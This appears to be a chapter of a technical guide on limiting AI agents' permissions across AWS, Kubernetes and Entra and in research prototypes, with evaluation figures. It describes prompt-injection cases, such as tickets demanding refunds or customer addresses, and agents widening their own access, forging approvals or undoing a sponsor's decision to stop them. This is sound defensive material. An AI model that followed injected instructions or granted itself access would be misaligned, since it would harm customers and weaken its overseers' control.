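Reading a program's code can reveal needs that haven't yet appeared in a log. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, did this for 789 applications made of small cloud functions, and found that the applications held 419 permissions on average but needed fewer than two. A company can't learn everything a language model will decide to do by reading code, but it can examine the code of each tool the model can call. If no tool can use a right, the company can suspend it without waiting for an inactivity period. For example,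 it could suspend permission to send mail through a connector that offers only a search tool.

### When records of use mislead

When agents share an identity, a right that one agent never uses can appear to be in use because another agent uses it, as with the returns agent and the payment credential described earlier. AWS log entries identify the user, role or service behind a request, so two agents that use one role can be hard to tell apart. Shared policies also tend to grant more unneeded permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured an overprivilege ratio of 96 where all of an application's functions shared a policy, against 3.6 where each had its own. Splitting a shared role can therefore reduce excess permissions before anyone studies how the role is used. *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion* (Moolrajani, 2023) reports that splitting one platform-administration role cut the permissions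 per user from 75 to 32.

An empty log can mean that the agent didn't use a right or that the system didn't record the use. To check, the technical administrator can have the agent use each right once in a test and then look for the log entry, which can take up to four hours to appear in the AWS console. If no entry appears, an inactivity rule would remove the right even if the agent used it often, so the company should instead set an end date for the right and ask the owner whether the agent still needs it.

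Background activity causes the opposite error by making unused access look used. Suppose the support agent's connector checks the shared drive for new files every hour. The log shows use every day, so an inactivity limit never takes effect, even though no ticket has needed a manual since day 155. Even one stray search on day 250, as in the earlier example, would extend the agent's access under the 120-day limit from day 275 to day 370. The company should count only operations that belong to a task, and exclude refused requests, health checks and automatic synchronisation.

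Emergency rights should be idle nearly all the time. AWS suggests a rule that automatically archives unused-access findings about a role used only for disaster recovery. This prevents a mistaken removal, but it also hides the role from people looking for surplus access, so the exemption should have an owner and a review date. A recovery exercise once or twice a year would show whether the right still works. An AI agent seldom needs to hold such a right between emergencies, so a person could activate it when one begins.

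### Making removal complete

Deleting a right from a policy may not end all access. Tokens and cached permission checks can outlast the change, and a copied API key keeps working until somebody deletes or disables it.

One token often covers several rights, so revoking it can cut off some the agent still needs. The technical administrator should first issue a credential for the remaining rights and switch the agent to it, then revoke the old tokens and keys. AWS follows the same order when it replaces a policy, attaching the new one before detaching the old. Restarting the agent clears permissions stored in memory, and the administrator should also clear any saved copies.

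The administrator should then try the removed operation with the old credential and confirm that the system refuses it. A refund test should use a test customer, so that no real customer is refunded if the removal has failed. On AWS, the administrator should check the result in the CloudTrail log, because the last-accessed report counts refused attempts as activity.

A removed right can also come back, because Model Context Protocol clients include their earlier scopes when they request a new one. If the support agent's client still has the refund scope saved on day 310, a server that approves known scopes automatically will grant it again. A deployment script can also restore the right by rebuilding the agent's role from an old template. The company has to delete the right from the client's saved scopes and from the template, and set the authorisation server to refuse it.

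## How can a platform stop an agent from widening its own access?

When the support agent's client asks for the refund scope again on day 310, the request does no harm as long as a person or program that the agent can't control decides whether to grant it. Agents often should ask for access, because they are usually the first to find out that a right is missing. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) warns that "if the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access", and it makes the other requirements for multi-agent systems depend on keeping this decision out of the agent's control.

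An agent's needs change from task to task. The agent works out what it needs from its own plan and memory, so an attacker who alters those also alters what it appears to need. If a system granted whatever the agent appeared to need, the attacker could widen the agent's access. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) concludes that access may change with need only within a limit that the need cannot change. A permission ceiling is one such limit. It is set outside the agent's control, and no grant to the agent can exceed it.

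### Why an instruction is not enough

If a company's prompt tells the support agent never to issue a refund without approval from finance, the model will probably comply most of the time. But the model receives both the prompt and the customer's ticket as text, and the ticket may contain instructions of its own. If the model follows the ticket's instructions instead and the refund tool works, the refund goes through. In the tool-choice experiments described earlier, an instruction to prefer weaker tools reduced the use of stronger ones but didn't stop it.

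In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared an instruction with checks on a server. They wrote 12 small tasks, seven of which involved an attack, an ambiguous request or an action that didn't match what the user had asked for. They used a script instead of a language model to simulate an agent that attempts the unsafe action.

| Control | Unsafe actions completed, out of 7 |
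|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 7 |
| Fixed permissions, with review of high-risk changes | 1 |
| Hiding tools that the request doesn't need | 2 |
| Checking each call against the request | 0 |
| Hiding tools and checking each call | 0 |

The script ignores instructions by design, so the result for the instruction doesn't show how often real models disobey. The other rows are more useful because they show what still works when the model disobeys completely. Hiding tools doesn't help when the agent misuses a tool it needs. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent submits 2350. A server can catch this only by checking the contents of the call.

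### Settings the agent must not change

A check on a server doesn't help much if the agent can edit the check. Many agents can write files, run commands or call administrative interfaces, and the settings that limit them are often stored in files or database records. For the support agent, the company might divide control of these settings as follows.

| Setting | Effect on access | Who may change it |
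|---|---|---|
| Access policies and group memberships | Give the agent its rights | Technical administrator, after approval |
| Permission ceiling | Caps every grant | Security team |
| Connector settings | Determine which servers and tools the agent can use | Technical administrator |
| Deployment templates | Restore rights when someone rebuilds the agent | Technical administrator, after a second person's review |
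| Approval records and automatic approval rules | Determine which requests succeed | Data owner |
| Logs and alerts | Show that something has changed | Security team |

Approval records belong in this table because an agent that can edit them can forge an approval, and a system that checks for approval before granting access will accept it. The agent can still draft a request or propose a change to a template, as long as a person has to accept it through an account the agent can't use. The company can test this by trying a harmless change to each setting with the agent's own credentials, and every attempt should fail.

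### Permission ceilings on AWS

AWS calls its version of a ceiling a permissions boundary. An administrator attaches it to a user or role alongside the ordinary policies that grant rights. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, the user or role can then perform only the operations that both allow:

effective rights = rights in the policy ∩ rights in the ceiling

Suppose the company's ticket system runs on AWS. The support agent's policy allows it to read and delete tickets, and its ceiling allows it to read and reply.

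| Operation | Policy | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Delete tickets | Allows | Does not allow | Refused |
| Reply to tickets | Does not allow | Allows | Refused |

The agent can only read. It can't reply, because a ceiling doesn't grant any access by itself. In an example from AWS, a user called Shirley has a ceiling that covers three services. Her only policy lets her create other users, which is an operation in a fourth service. The ceiling and the policy don't overlap, so she can't do anything.

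A ceiling limits how far privilege creep can go, but doesn't remove rights beneath it. If the support agent's ceiling covers all six of its rights, the refund right and the shared drive stay open for a combined 341 unneeded days by day 300. If the ceiling excludes the shared drive, the grant on day 150 has no effect and the total falls to 196 days, but the company must copy the manuals somewhere the agent can read them.

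The company can put an end date on part of a ceiling too. Suppose the ceiling also excludes refunds, and the finance director raises it on day 90 to allow them until day 120. On day 120 the agent loses the ability to issue refunds, even if everyone has forgotten about the grant, so the right sits idle for only 16 days. The company should still delete the grant, because it would work again if somebody raised the ceiling for another reason.

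The intersection rule has documented exceptions. On AWS, a resource such as a storage container or a stored password can have its own policy listing who may use it. Whether the ceiling blocks access that this policy grants depends on whom the policy names and on whether the ceiling explicitly denies the operation or just leaves it out. The table below applies within one AWS account and assumes that no other policy denies the request.

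| Named in the resource's policy | Ceiling leaves the operation out | Ceiling explicitly denies it |
|---|---|---|
| A role | Refused | Refused |
| One session of a role | Allowed | Refused |
| A user | Allowed | Refused |

The middle row applies to agents, because a program that takes on a role makes its requests through a session of that role. An agent's ceiling should therefore explicitly deny whatever the agent must never do, such as changing access policies or opening payroll records. The company should also prevent the agent from editing the policies attached to resources.

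AWS also describes how to let someone administer access beneath a ceiling. In its example, an administrator called María wants her colleague Zhang to create user accounts. Zhang's own ceiling lets him create a user only if he attaches a second ceiling, which María has written for new users. He can't edit either ceiling, remove one from any account, or access María's account. When Zhang forgets to attach the second ceiling to a new user, AWS refuses to create the account until he adds it.

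The platform must prevent deletion of a permission ceiling because, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, removing one can increase what a user may do. An agent that creates accounts would need the same restrictions as Zhang. María's example protects only one administrator. Zhang can still reset passwords and create access keys for everyone else, so a company with several administrators should exclude all of them from those permissions.

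Even with these controls, Zhang can create a user who can open storage that Zhang himself can't. AWS says María is in effect trusting Zhang with that storage. When a company judges how much access an agent has, it should count any access the agent could give to the accounts it creates.

AWS also offers service control policies, which set a limit for a whole account. A request then succeeds only if the account's limit, the agent's ceiling and the ordinary policy all allow it. This would protect the company if an account administrator made a mistake with the agent's ceiling.

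### Kubernetes and copied rights

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a group of machines called a cluster, prevents accounts from granting permissions they don't have. An account can create, change or assign a role only if it already has every permission in that role, over the same part of the cluster. For example, Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that a user who can't list the stored secrets across the cluster can't create a role that allows this.

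Two permissions override the test. "Escalate" lets an account add rights it lacks to a role, and "bind" lets it assign a role that includes rights it lacks. An agent should have neither unless its job is to administer access.

The Kubernetes rule stops an account from creating a role stronger than its own, but lets it copy the rights it has. Suppose the payment system followed the same rule. On day 100, the support agent creates an account for a helper program and gives it the refund right, which the agent holds at the time. On day 120, the company removes the right from the support agent. On day 300, 180 days later, the helper still has it, without an accountable owner, a justification or an end date. The helper never had more access than the support agent once had, so there was no escalation, but this is still privilege creep. It is harder to find than the original creep because checking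 the support agent's access would not reveal it.

Most agents don't need to create accounts or assign roles, so a company should withhold both rights by default. If an agent does need them, each account it creates should have an accountable owner and a limit on its permissions from the start. The account's rights should end no later than the agent's own.

Permissions that don't mention roles can also pass on rights. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to start programs in one part of a cluster also gives indirect access to whatever the service accounts there can reach. Permission to issue tokens or act as another user has a similar effect. Administrators should review these as permissions to grant access. They should also delete a former user's role assignments along with the account, because a new account with the same name would inherit them.

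Some Kubernetes features can also let access build up unintentionally. A wildcard permission covers object types that don't exist yet, so it grows as new types are added to the cluster. The command that brings roles into line with a configuration file keeps rights that the file doesn't mention unless an option is set to remove them. A company that narrows a template but forgets this option will leave the old rights in place.

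### Access that can only narrow during a session

Zhu and Wang propose a further limit on top of an agent's ordinary permissions. A gateway, which is a server that every request must pass through, reads the user's instruction and issues a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action it justifies. The certificate can reduce the agent's access but never add to it:

access in this session ⊆ access under the fixed policy

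In the paper's example, an agent has permission to read and export records. A user asks it to show this period's records and summarise anything unusual. The certificate covers only reading and summarising, so the gateway hides the export tool and refuses the call if the agent tries to export anyway. If an attached document contains an instruction to export all records, the certificate doesn't change, because the gateway bases it only on the user's own message.

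An agent sometimes needs more access partway through a session. For example, a user might ask it to find duplicate records and then delete the one the user picks. The gateway issues a certificate for finding the records. It issues a separate one for deletion only after the user has chosen a record and confirmed, so the agent gains access during the session without granting it to itself.

The agent can't exceed its fixed policy, even if the software that interprets the user's message gets it completely wrong, because the gateway checks that policy separately. This holds as long as every request goes through the gateway, so the agent must have no credential that works without it. The design gives a weaker guarantee that the agent will stay within what the user asked for, because that depends on the certificate being accurate and the gateway correctly predicting what each call will do.

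In Zhu and Wang's trials with language models, the models completed no unsafe actions, but in 9% to 27% of the attack or mismatch cases the gateway accepted a draft of an action that the user's request didn't justify. None of these drafts took effect, but each would have taken up a reviewer's time, and a tired reviewer might have approved one. The researchers wrote both the synthetic tasks and the correct answers.

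Narrowing an agent's access for one session also doesn't narrow the fixed policy. On day 300, the gateway might still offer the support agent the refund tool for a billing complaint, so the company has to remove the agent's right to use that tool from the policy.

### Passing work to sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, which may hand part of that to a third. If each passes on its full credentials, access spreads to agents that need very little of it. OAuth's token exchange procedure can record who acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the access passed along it. For example, three agents that handle the same token could all be able to issue refunds, even if the log accurately records each of them.

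Several recent designs require each sub-agent's access to fit inside its parent's. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares the two by purpose, types of data, operations, destinations for the output and number of further handovers. In its example, a coordinating agent summarises confidential contracts and can send results to the user or to internal systems. It may create a formatting agent that can send results only to the user. If the coordinating agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses before the formatting agent receives anything.

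*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds spending limits and end dates:

sub-agent's rights ⊆ parent's rights

sub-agent's budget ≤ what remains of the parent's budget

sub-agent's end date ≤ parent's end date

Each sub-agent's budget has to come out of what remains of its parent's. Suppose the support agent may refund up to $600 a day and creates three sub-agents with budgets of $300 each. Each budget is smaller than the parent's, but together they total $900. The system has to deduct each budget as the agent assigns it, so that the first two use up the $600 and the third request fails. It also has to avoid giving the same $300 to two sub-agents when requests arrive at the same time.

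A sub-agent may also need access that its parent doesn't have. AOS requires the sub-agent to get a new grant from an independent authority, so the parent can't pass on access it never held. The company can then decide whether the sub-agent should have that access, and the grant gets its own record.

Withdrawal has to reach the sub-agents as well. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that rechecks every link in the chain each time an agent uses its access. With this system, removing the support agent's refund right on day 120 would have ended the helper program's too. *Always-On Agents* describes another design, in which a sub-agent's access expires soon after its parent stops running. A disconnected agent may not receive notice of a withdrawal immediately, so the design also records the longest delay the company will tolerate, and the paper recommends short grants for high-risk rights.

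None of this ensures that the parent passes on only the rights the sub-agent needs. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses tokens that each holder can restrict further but never expand, and acknowledges that the tokens can't be used to determine which rights a request warrants. The narrowing rule would allow a support agent to give all six of its rights to a sub-agent that only translates tickets.

### Requests, barred roles and software owners in Entra

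An agent in Microsoft Entra can request an access package for itself, and whether someone else must approve the request depends on how an administrator has set up the package. The agent can effectively grant its own request if the package needs no approval, or if the agent can act through an approver's account. According to Microsoft, packages can contain group memberships and administrative roles as well as permissions for particular applications. Before approving a group membership, an approver should find out who can add rights to that group later, since the agent would receive those too.

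Microsoft also bars every customer's agents from many powerful roles and permissions, and even an administrator can't consent to them for an agent. Microsoft says the list will change over time. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes an attempt to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 of them, including permission to read all chats. Of the 944 that Entra allowed, Compass Security rated six as dangerous.

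That isn't surprising, because Microsoft has to choose a list that suits all its customers, including those whose agents have demanding jobs. For a support agent, nearly all of the 944 would be too much. A company should treat the list as protection against the worst mistakes and set a much lower ceiling for each of its agents.

Entra lets a software account be an agent's owner, with the power to restart the agent, replace its sponsors and appoint other owners. This is reasonable for a deployment program that follows fixed steps, if people review changes to the program. But if an agent could control its own owner account, it could undo its sponsor's decision to stop it.

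An agent that controls an owner account would still need an approver to agree to a new access package. That protection fails if the company has made the sponsor the approver, because the owner can choose the sponsor. A company should therefore make sure that no agent controls an owner account for itself or for another agent that shares its blueprint, and should name approvers separately from sponsors. The blueprint needs similar protection, because agent identities inherit some of their permissions from it.

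Documentation doesn't guarantee that a limit works. Microsoft described its Agent ID Administrator role as covering only agents, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that the role could also take control of other software accounts. If one of those accounts had high privileges, someone with the role could gain much wider access. The researchers reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft fixed it across its cloud services on April 9, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026). A company that relies on a limit should test it by trying a few operations it should block, and repeat the test when the platform changes.

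### When a connector's tools change

A platform can block tools that a supplier later adds to a connector by listing the permitted tools by name. Harness (2026), which sells software-delivery products, describes two agents that share a connector to Jira, a work-tracking system. One needs to create issues and the other only reads them. An administrator lists the tools that anyone may use through the connector, each agent's configuration lists the tools it needs, and a gateway permits only those on both lists. A new tool from the supplier is on neither list, so it stays blocked until somebody adds it to both.

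Harness also separates permission to attach a connector to an agent from permission to build one, and its gateway keeps the connector's credentials from the agent. All of this comes from the company's own description of its product. The company notes that a connector has no tool restrictions by default, so the protection begins only once an administrator writes the list.

A platform that checks only a tool's name against a list can't detect when a permitted tool starts doing more than before. *Always-On Agents* describes a design that ties each grant to a signed version of the tool's definition, so a redefined tool needs a new grant. In the first section's example, the reporting tool that began to email its reports would stop working until a person approved the change. If a supplier changed what the tool does on its server without changing the definition, only the rights attached to the credential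 would limit the damage, which is another reason to keep those rights narrow.

### Alerts on permission changes

Alerts can help the company notice when ceilings and approval rules fail because of a mistake or an unknown flaw. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends alerts in near real time whenever someone changes an agent's policies. Changes to the other settings in the table above should trigger the same alerts, and so should new accounts that an agent creates. The alerts should go to someone who can reverse the change, through a channel that the agent can't write to or switch off.

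An alert arrives after the change, so its value depends on how quickly someone responds. Suppose a faulty script gives the support agent permission to issue refunds at 2 a.m., and the security team reads the alert at 9 a.m. If the agent handles 100 tickets a day at a steady rate, it will have handled about 29 by then. With a limit of $60 per refund, it could have paid out $1,740. A program could prevent most of this loss by comparing each change with the approval records and suspending any new permission that has no matching approval.

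AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever the agent reports an access error, without first checking whether the attempted action fits its purpose. AWS describes the result as steady privilege creep that no single review catches. An administrator who does this lets the agent decide its own access, because every failed attempt leads to a new permission.

### Agents whose job is to administer access

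Some agents handle other people's requests for access, so a company can't forbid them to grant rights. Kubernetes offers two ways to set up such an agent. The agent can hold every right it grants, as Kubernetes normally requires, but then it can also use those rights itself. Or it can have the "bind" permission for a few named roles, which lets it assign those roles without holding their rights. Kubernetes' own example of "bind" restricts which roles an account may assign and in which part of the cluster, but not who receives them. A company that uses "bind" therefore needs a separate check to stop the agent from assigning a role to itself or to an account it controls.

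The second method still seems better for most purposes, because the agent has no day-to-day use for the rights it assigns. But platforms don't always allow such a narrow arrangement. According to Microsoft, custom roles in Entra can't cover managing agent identities, so an administrator must use one of two built-in roles. An administering agent with one small duty may therefore receive much more power than it needs. Making it the owner of a few specific agents would limit its reach but also give it control of their credentials and sponsors.

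Requiring a person to approve every request would remove much of the benefit of having the agent. Suppose an access-desk agent receives 50 requests a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, or over four hours in total. If 45 are for routine applications that the company has already approved for everyone in a department, a fixed program can check the employee's department and grant those. The agent then prepares the other five for a person, who can review them in 25 minutes.

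A fixed program should make the access decision because the agent reads requests written by other people, and any of them might contain a false claim or a malicious instruction. The agent can collect the details and explain a refusal, but the program should take the employee's department from the personnel system and the permitted applications from a list that the agent can't edit. Some requests will wait longer than they would if the agent decided, but the delay is worth accepting for rights that move money or give access to other people's accounts.

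## Can software decide which permissions each task needs?

The access-desk program can settle most requests from a list of applications already approved for each department. Nobody can write such a list for every ticket a support agent might receive, so researchers have built several systems to infer the necessary permissions from the task. If a customer asked when an order would arrive, the software would let the agent read that ticket, look up the order and reply, and the access would end with the task. No owner would have to remember to remove it, and the agent would have no leftover permission to issue refunds on day 300.

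### Permission fatigue and privilege creep

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that arise when users manage an agent's permissions. Permission fatigue sets in when users are asked so often that they look less carefully at each request. Privilege creep occurs because users allow something under a deadline and rarely go back to revoke it.

Limiting the permissions an agent keeps can mean more confirmation prompts for the user, and reducing the prompts can leave the agent with more access. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) simulated three months of requests to an agent connected to Gmail. A user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests, because by then the agent held every permission it would ask for. A user who always chose "Allow once" left the agent with no lasting permissions but had to confirm far more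 often than any other simulated user.

A company can reduce fatigue by letting a model answer permission requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic responded with an "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which models decide whether to approve an action. The models missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

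Auto mode interrupts people less, but Rathee and colleagues point out that it doesn't address privilege creep, because users still have to maintain their own list of exceptions. It can also miss what a command will do. For example, it blocks a command that deletes every file but may allow a harmlessly named script that contains it.

### Four ways to choose permissions

MiniScope, Pincer and the system in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) are working prototypes. Elastic least privilege, the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues to lend agents authority in small amounts, exists only as a design.

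| | MiniScope | Progent | Pincer | Elastic least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The agent's planned tool calls and each service's scopes | The user's task, then the results of tool calls | The user's requests, past file access and the file the agent wants | The right the agent wants, what it already holds and its recent requests |
| Who or what decides | A solver proposes scopes and the user approves them | A model writes rules and an approver accepts or refuses expansions | A second model | A formula, within limits set by the owner |
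| Where enforcement happens | Between the agent and the services | Between the agent and its tools | In the operating system | Where the agent obtains credentials |
| When access ends | With the session, unless the user chose "Always allow" | When the rules narrow or a new task begins | With the task | When a lease expires, the agent gives it up or the budget runs out |

MiniScope treats the choice as a calculation. It uses each service's documentation to find out which scopes permit which operations. There is often more than one possibility. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations are available by several routes. The solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every operation in the agent's plan:

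total cost = sum of the costs of the chosen scopes

By default, the solver scores each scope by the number of operations it permits, and lower scores are better. If the support agent needs to look up a charge, and one scope permits 4 payment operations while another permits 30, the solver chooses the first. This is a poor measure of harm, since a scope with two operations that move money scores lower than one with ten that read a public catalogue. Developers can substitute a better measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set is unique. If two sets tie, the calculation gives a company no basis for choosing between them.

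A bigger limitation is that the solver finds the least access needed for the agent's plan, which may be more than the user's task needs. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly determines that this requires full access to Gmail. Protection still depends on the user reading the permission prompt, noticing that the request makes no sense, and refusing it.

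Progent's rules can also limit the details of a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first rule allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so a model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. A solver compares each new set of rules with the old one:

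calls allowed after the update ⊆ calls allowed before it

An update takes effect automatically if the solver shows that it doesn't expand the agent's permissions. Otherwise it needs approval. A malicious email might cause the model to propose a rule that allows sending mail to an attacker, but the solver would classify the rule as an expansion, so it would need approval.

In Pincer, the agent must request files from a second model, which Rathee and colleagues call the user's "digital twin". The twin votes three times on each request, and all three votes must be in favour. The first vote is based on the user's own requests and a record of past file access. The second also considers the file's contents and the agent's reason for requesting it. The third uses an estimate, made before the work began, of which files the task would need.

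The twin sees only scrambled file names, except when it makes that estimate. Without the scrambling, an attacker could add a file called "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt" to a shared project and wait for the user to ask about taxes. Scrambling each part of the path separately hides the misleading name but still shows which files share a folder. The operating system then enforces the decision, so the agent can't open a forbidden file by hiding the command in a script. The prototype controls only files, so a payment connector would need a different form of enforcement.

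Elastic least privilege puts a price on access. Each extra right costs the agent something for every minute it holds it, and the agent pays from a budget that refills over time. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the formula is:

cost per minute = power of the extra rights × closeness to a forbidden combination

In the worked example, reading has a power of 1 and writing a power of 3. Whatever its budget, a session cannot combine exposure to strangers' text, access to sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside. A session with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3.

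Suppose an agent must fix a public program after reading text written by strangers. Reading the code uses 1.5 points a minute, while read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. If the agent holds both rights for 20 minutes, it uses 240 points. If it only reads for the first 14 minutes and adds write access for the last six, it uses 93. The agent sees these rates before it chooses, but nobody knows yet whether models would respond to them. In the tool-choice tests described earlier, labels and an instruction reduced the use of stronger tools but did not end it.

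### What the evaluations measured

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared its solver with language models that chose the scopes themselves. The solver's answer was the standard, so no model could score better than the solver. Commercial models matched its answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. On average, GPT-5's choices permitted only 3% to 12% more operations than the solver's, while Qwen3-30B's permitted 28% to 119% more. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. The evaluation covered minimal access, speed and the number of confirmations, but they did not report how often attacks succeeded or tasks failed.

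The same solver found six commercial connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, although the connector advertised only reading. These findings date from December 2025, and the connectors may have changed since. A company can make the same comparison for its own connectors without adopting MiniScope.

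Shi and colleagues tested Progent against malicious instructions on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents could still complete their tasks about as well. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules.

To represent a careless user, the researchers had the approver in these tests accept every expansion. The low attack rates therefore came from the rules the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee. The first set of rules, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text, had already reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver would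 detect this, but an approver who accepts everything would let it through. But only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough that a person might consider each one properly.

Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on 138 attacks and 161 legitimate tasks. The tests used two fictional users, a software developer and a litigator, each with an invented history of work. The baselines included a model with general safety instructions, a model that also learned from the user's history, and two systems adapted from Conseca, an earlier design that writes a policy when the task begins. The percentages below cover only cases in which the agent requested the file in question.

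| System | Forbidden files granted, developer | Forbidden files granted, litigator | Needed files granted, developer | Needed files granted, litigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety instructions | 48.9% | 30.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| Learning from unprotected history | 61.9% | 32.6% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Policy written at the start | 63.5% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 98.1% |
| Same kind of policy, applied by a model | 59.8% | 18.2% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
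| Pincer | 28.4% | 8.1% | 89.7% | 90.9% |

Pincer granted about half as many forbidden files as the best alternative for each user, but it refused roughly one needed file in ten. If it refused one in ten of a support agent's requests, and the agent handled 100 tickets a day with one request each, about ten tickets a day would stall or go to a person. The figures don't show how many tasks failed, because an agent may finish without a refused file or fail even with the right one. The developer's tests used a different model from the litigator's, so the difference between the two users' results could come from the models or the files.

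The baselines used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors bill for) as an agent with no such protection. Pincer used two to three times as many as the baselines. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce Pincer's token use, partly by letting the agent request several files at once.

The only evidence for elastic least privilege is a short simulation, with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose to show how the design behaves. A malicious instruction makes the simulated agent request access to one private code repository a minute. The agent gains access to eight before the budget runs out after about 18 minutes, and a ban on combining certain permissions stops it from publishing them. The simulation illustrates the design but does not measure security or lost work.

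These results can't be used to rank the four systems because the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The paper recommends measuring wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The results may also not apply to other kinds of work. Checks like these are untested in software repositories, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), and the documentation there often contains real commands, some of which an agent must follow and some of which it must ignore.

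### Can a model find the right boundary?

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests whether a model can decide which permissions a task needs. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic tasks for agents that use the command line. The model reads each task and its environment, then lists which files the agent should be able to read, write or run. People reviewed the correct permissions, and programs checked whether the agent could still do the task and whether attacks succeeded.

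The models often left out permissions that a later step required while also granting others that were unused or sensitive. For a billing question, that would mean letting the support agent read the finance report but not the customer's record. Telling such a model to be more cautious might remove access to the finance report, but it wouldn't add access to the customer's record and could remove other access the agent needs. More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. It made each model err more consistently in its own direction, granting either too much access or too little.

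Models chose permissions better when they split the decision into two steps, first simulating the task and listing everything it might need, then questioning each item. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too restrictive, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested. A company that has a model draft permissions should probably ask for the two steps separately.

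Some task descriptions don't specify which permissions the agent needs. "Sort out this customer's billing problem" could mean explaining a charge, correcting an address or paying a refund. The company has to decide which of these the agent may do, and even a better model can't infer that decision before the company has made it.

Models are also less reliable when they can't find out whether something is allowed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao, 2026) gave models ordinary workplace requests along with company records and policies. In a controlled part of the study, with 27 matched tasks, six models carried out a restricted action in 3.5% of cases when the records showed it wasn't permitted and in 10.3% when the evidence about permission was missing. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions in the missing-evidence condition, and the difference was much smaller on the other tasks.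 Still, old connectors often lack such records, and a fixed rule can refuse every request that lacks one.

A model that grants access can be misled into granting too much. Pincer limits this risk by formally guaranteeing that it grants access only if the first vote, which sees no free text from outsiders, is in favour. But a model also casts that vote, and it can be wrong. In the developer's tests, the twin granted more than a quarter of the forbidden requests that reached it.

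It is therefore safest to use a model's predictions only to narrow access within a limit that the model can't change. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that grants a permission only if it falls within the department's limit, a model predicts that the task needs it, and it doesn't create a banned combination of permissions. The department's limit is the same for every task, so the model's prediction narrows access further. If the prediction is wrong, or an attacker manipulates the text the model reads, a support agent might receive a permission it doesn't need, but never one outside its department's limit.

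### Do inferred permissions end?

The survey *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works on persistent agents. Only 72 of them address authority, and few of those provide a way to revoke it. All four systems here limit how long access lasts, but privilege creep can return in each.

MiniScope carries anything the user always allows into later sessions until the user removes it. Within a session, its solver keeps every scope the agent already has and only looks for scopes to add. Progent writes new rules for each task, but it controls only the calls that pass through it and leaves the connector's credential unchanged, so another program that can use the credential directly still has the old rights. Yu and colleagues note that authorising each call is different from keeping privileges minimal over time. Even their ideal lease assumed that somebody knew what every step required.

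Pincer revokes file access after each task, but the twin learns from past activity. If a similar system had recorded the support agent issuing refunds from day 90 to day 104, it might still treat that history on day 300 as evidence that refunds are part of the job. Rathee and colleagues say that the twin removes stale policies, but their two main measures don't test this because neither tracks a permission after the need for it ends.

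Elastic least privilege has a similar difficulty. The system suggests making a right permanent if an agent leases it often enough, and removing permanent rights that go unused. If the threshold were five of the last ten tasks, the refund right could pass it within a day during the wave of billing complaints. The owner would have to recognise that the demand was temporary and either refuse the suggestion or accept it with an end date.

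### Harm done with rights the task needs

Even perfect inference would leave a more serious problem, because an agent can do great harm with rights its task requires. Suppose on day 300 a customer asks the support agent about a late order. The ticket also contains an instruction to look up 500 other customers and list their addresses in the reply. The agent needs to read customer records and answer tickets, and it does both every day, so no review, expiry date or inactivity limit should remove either right.

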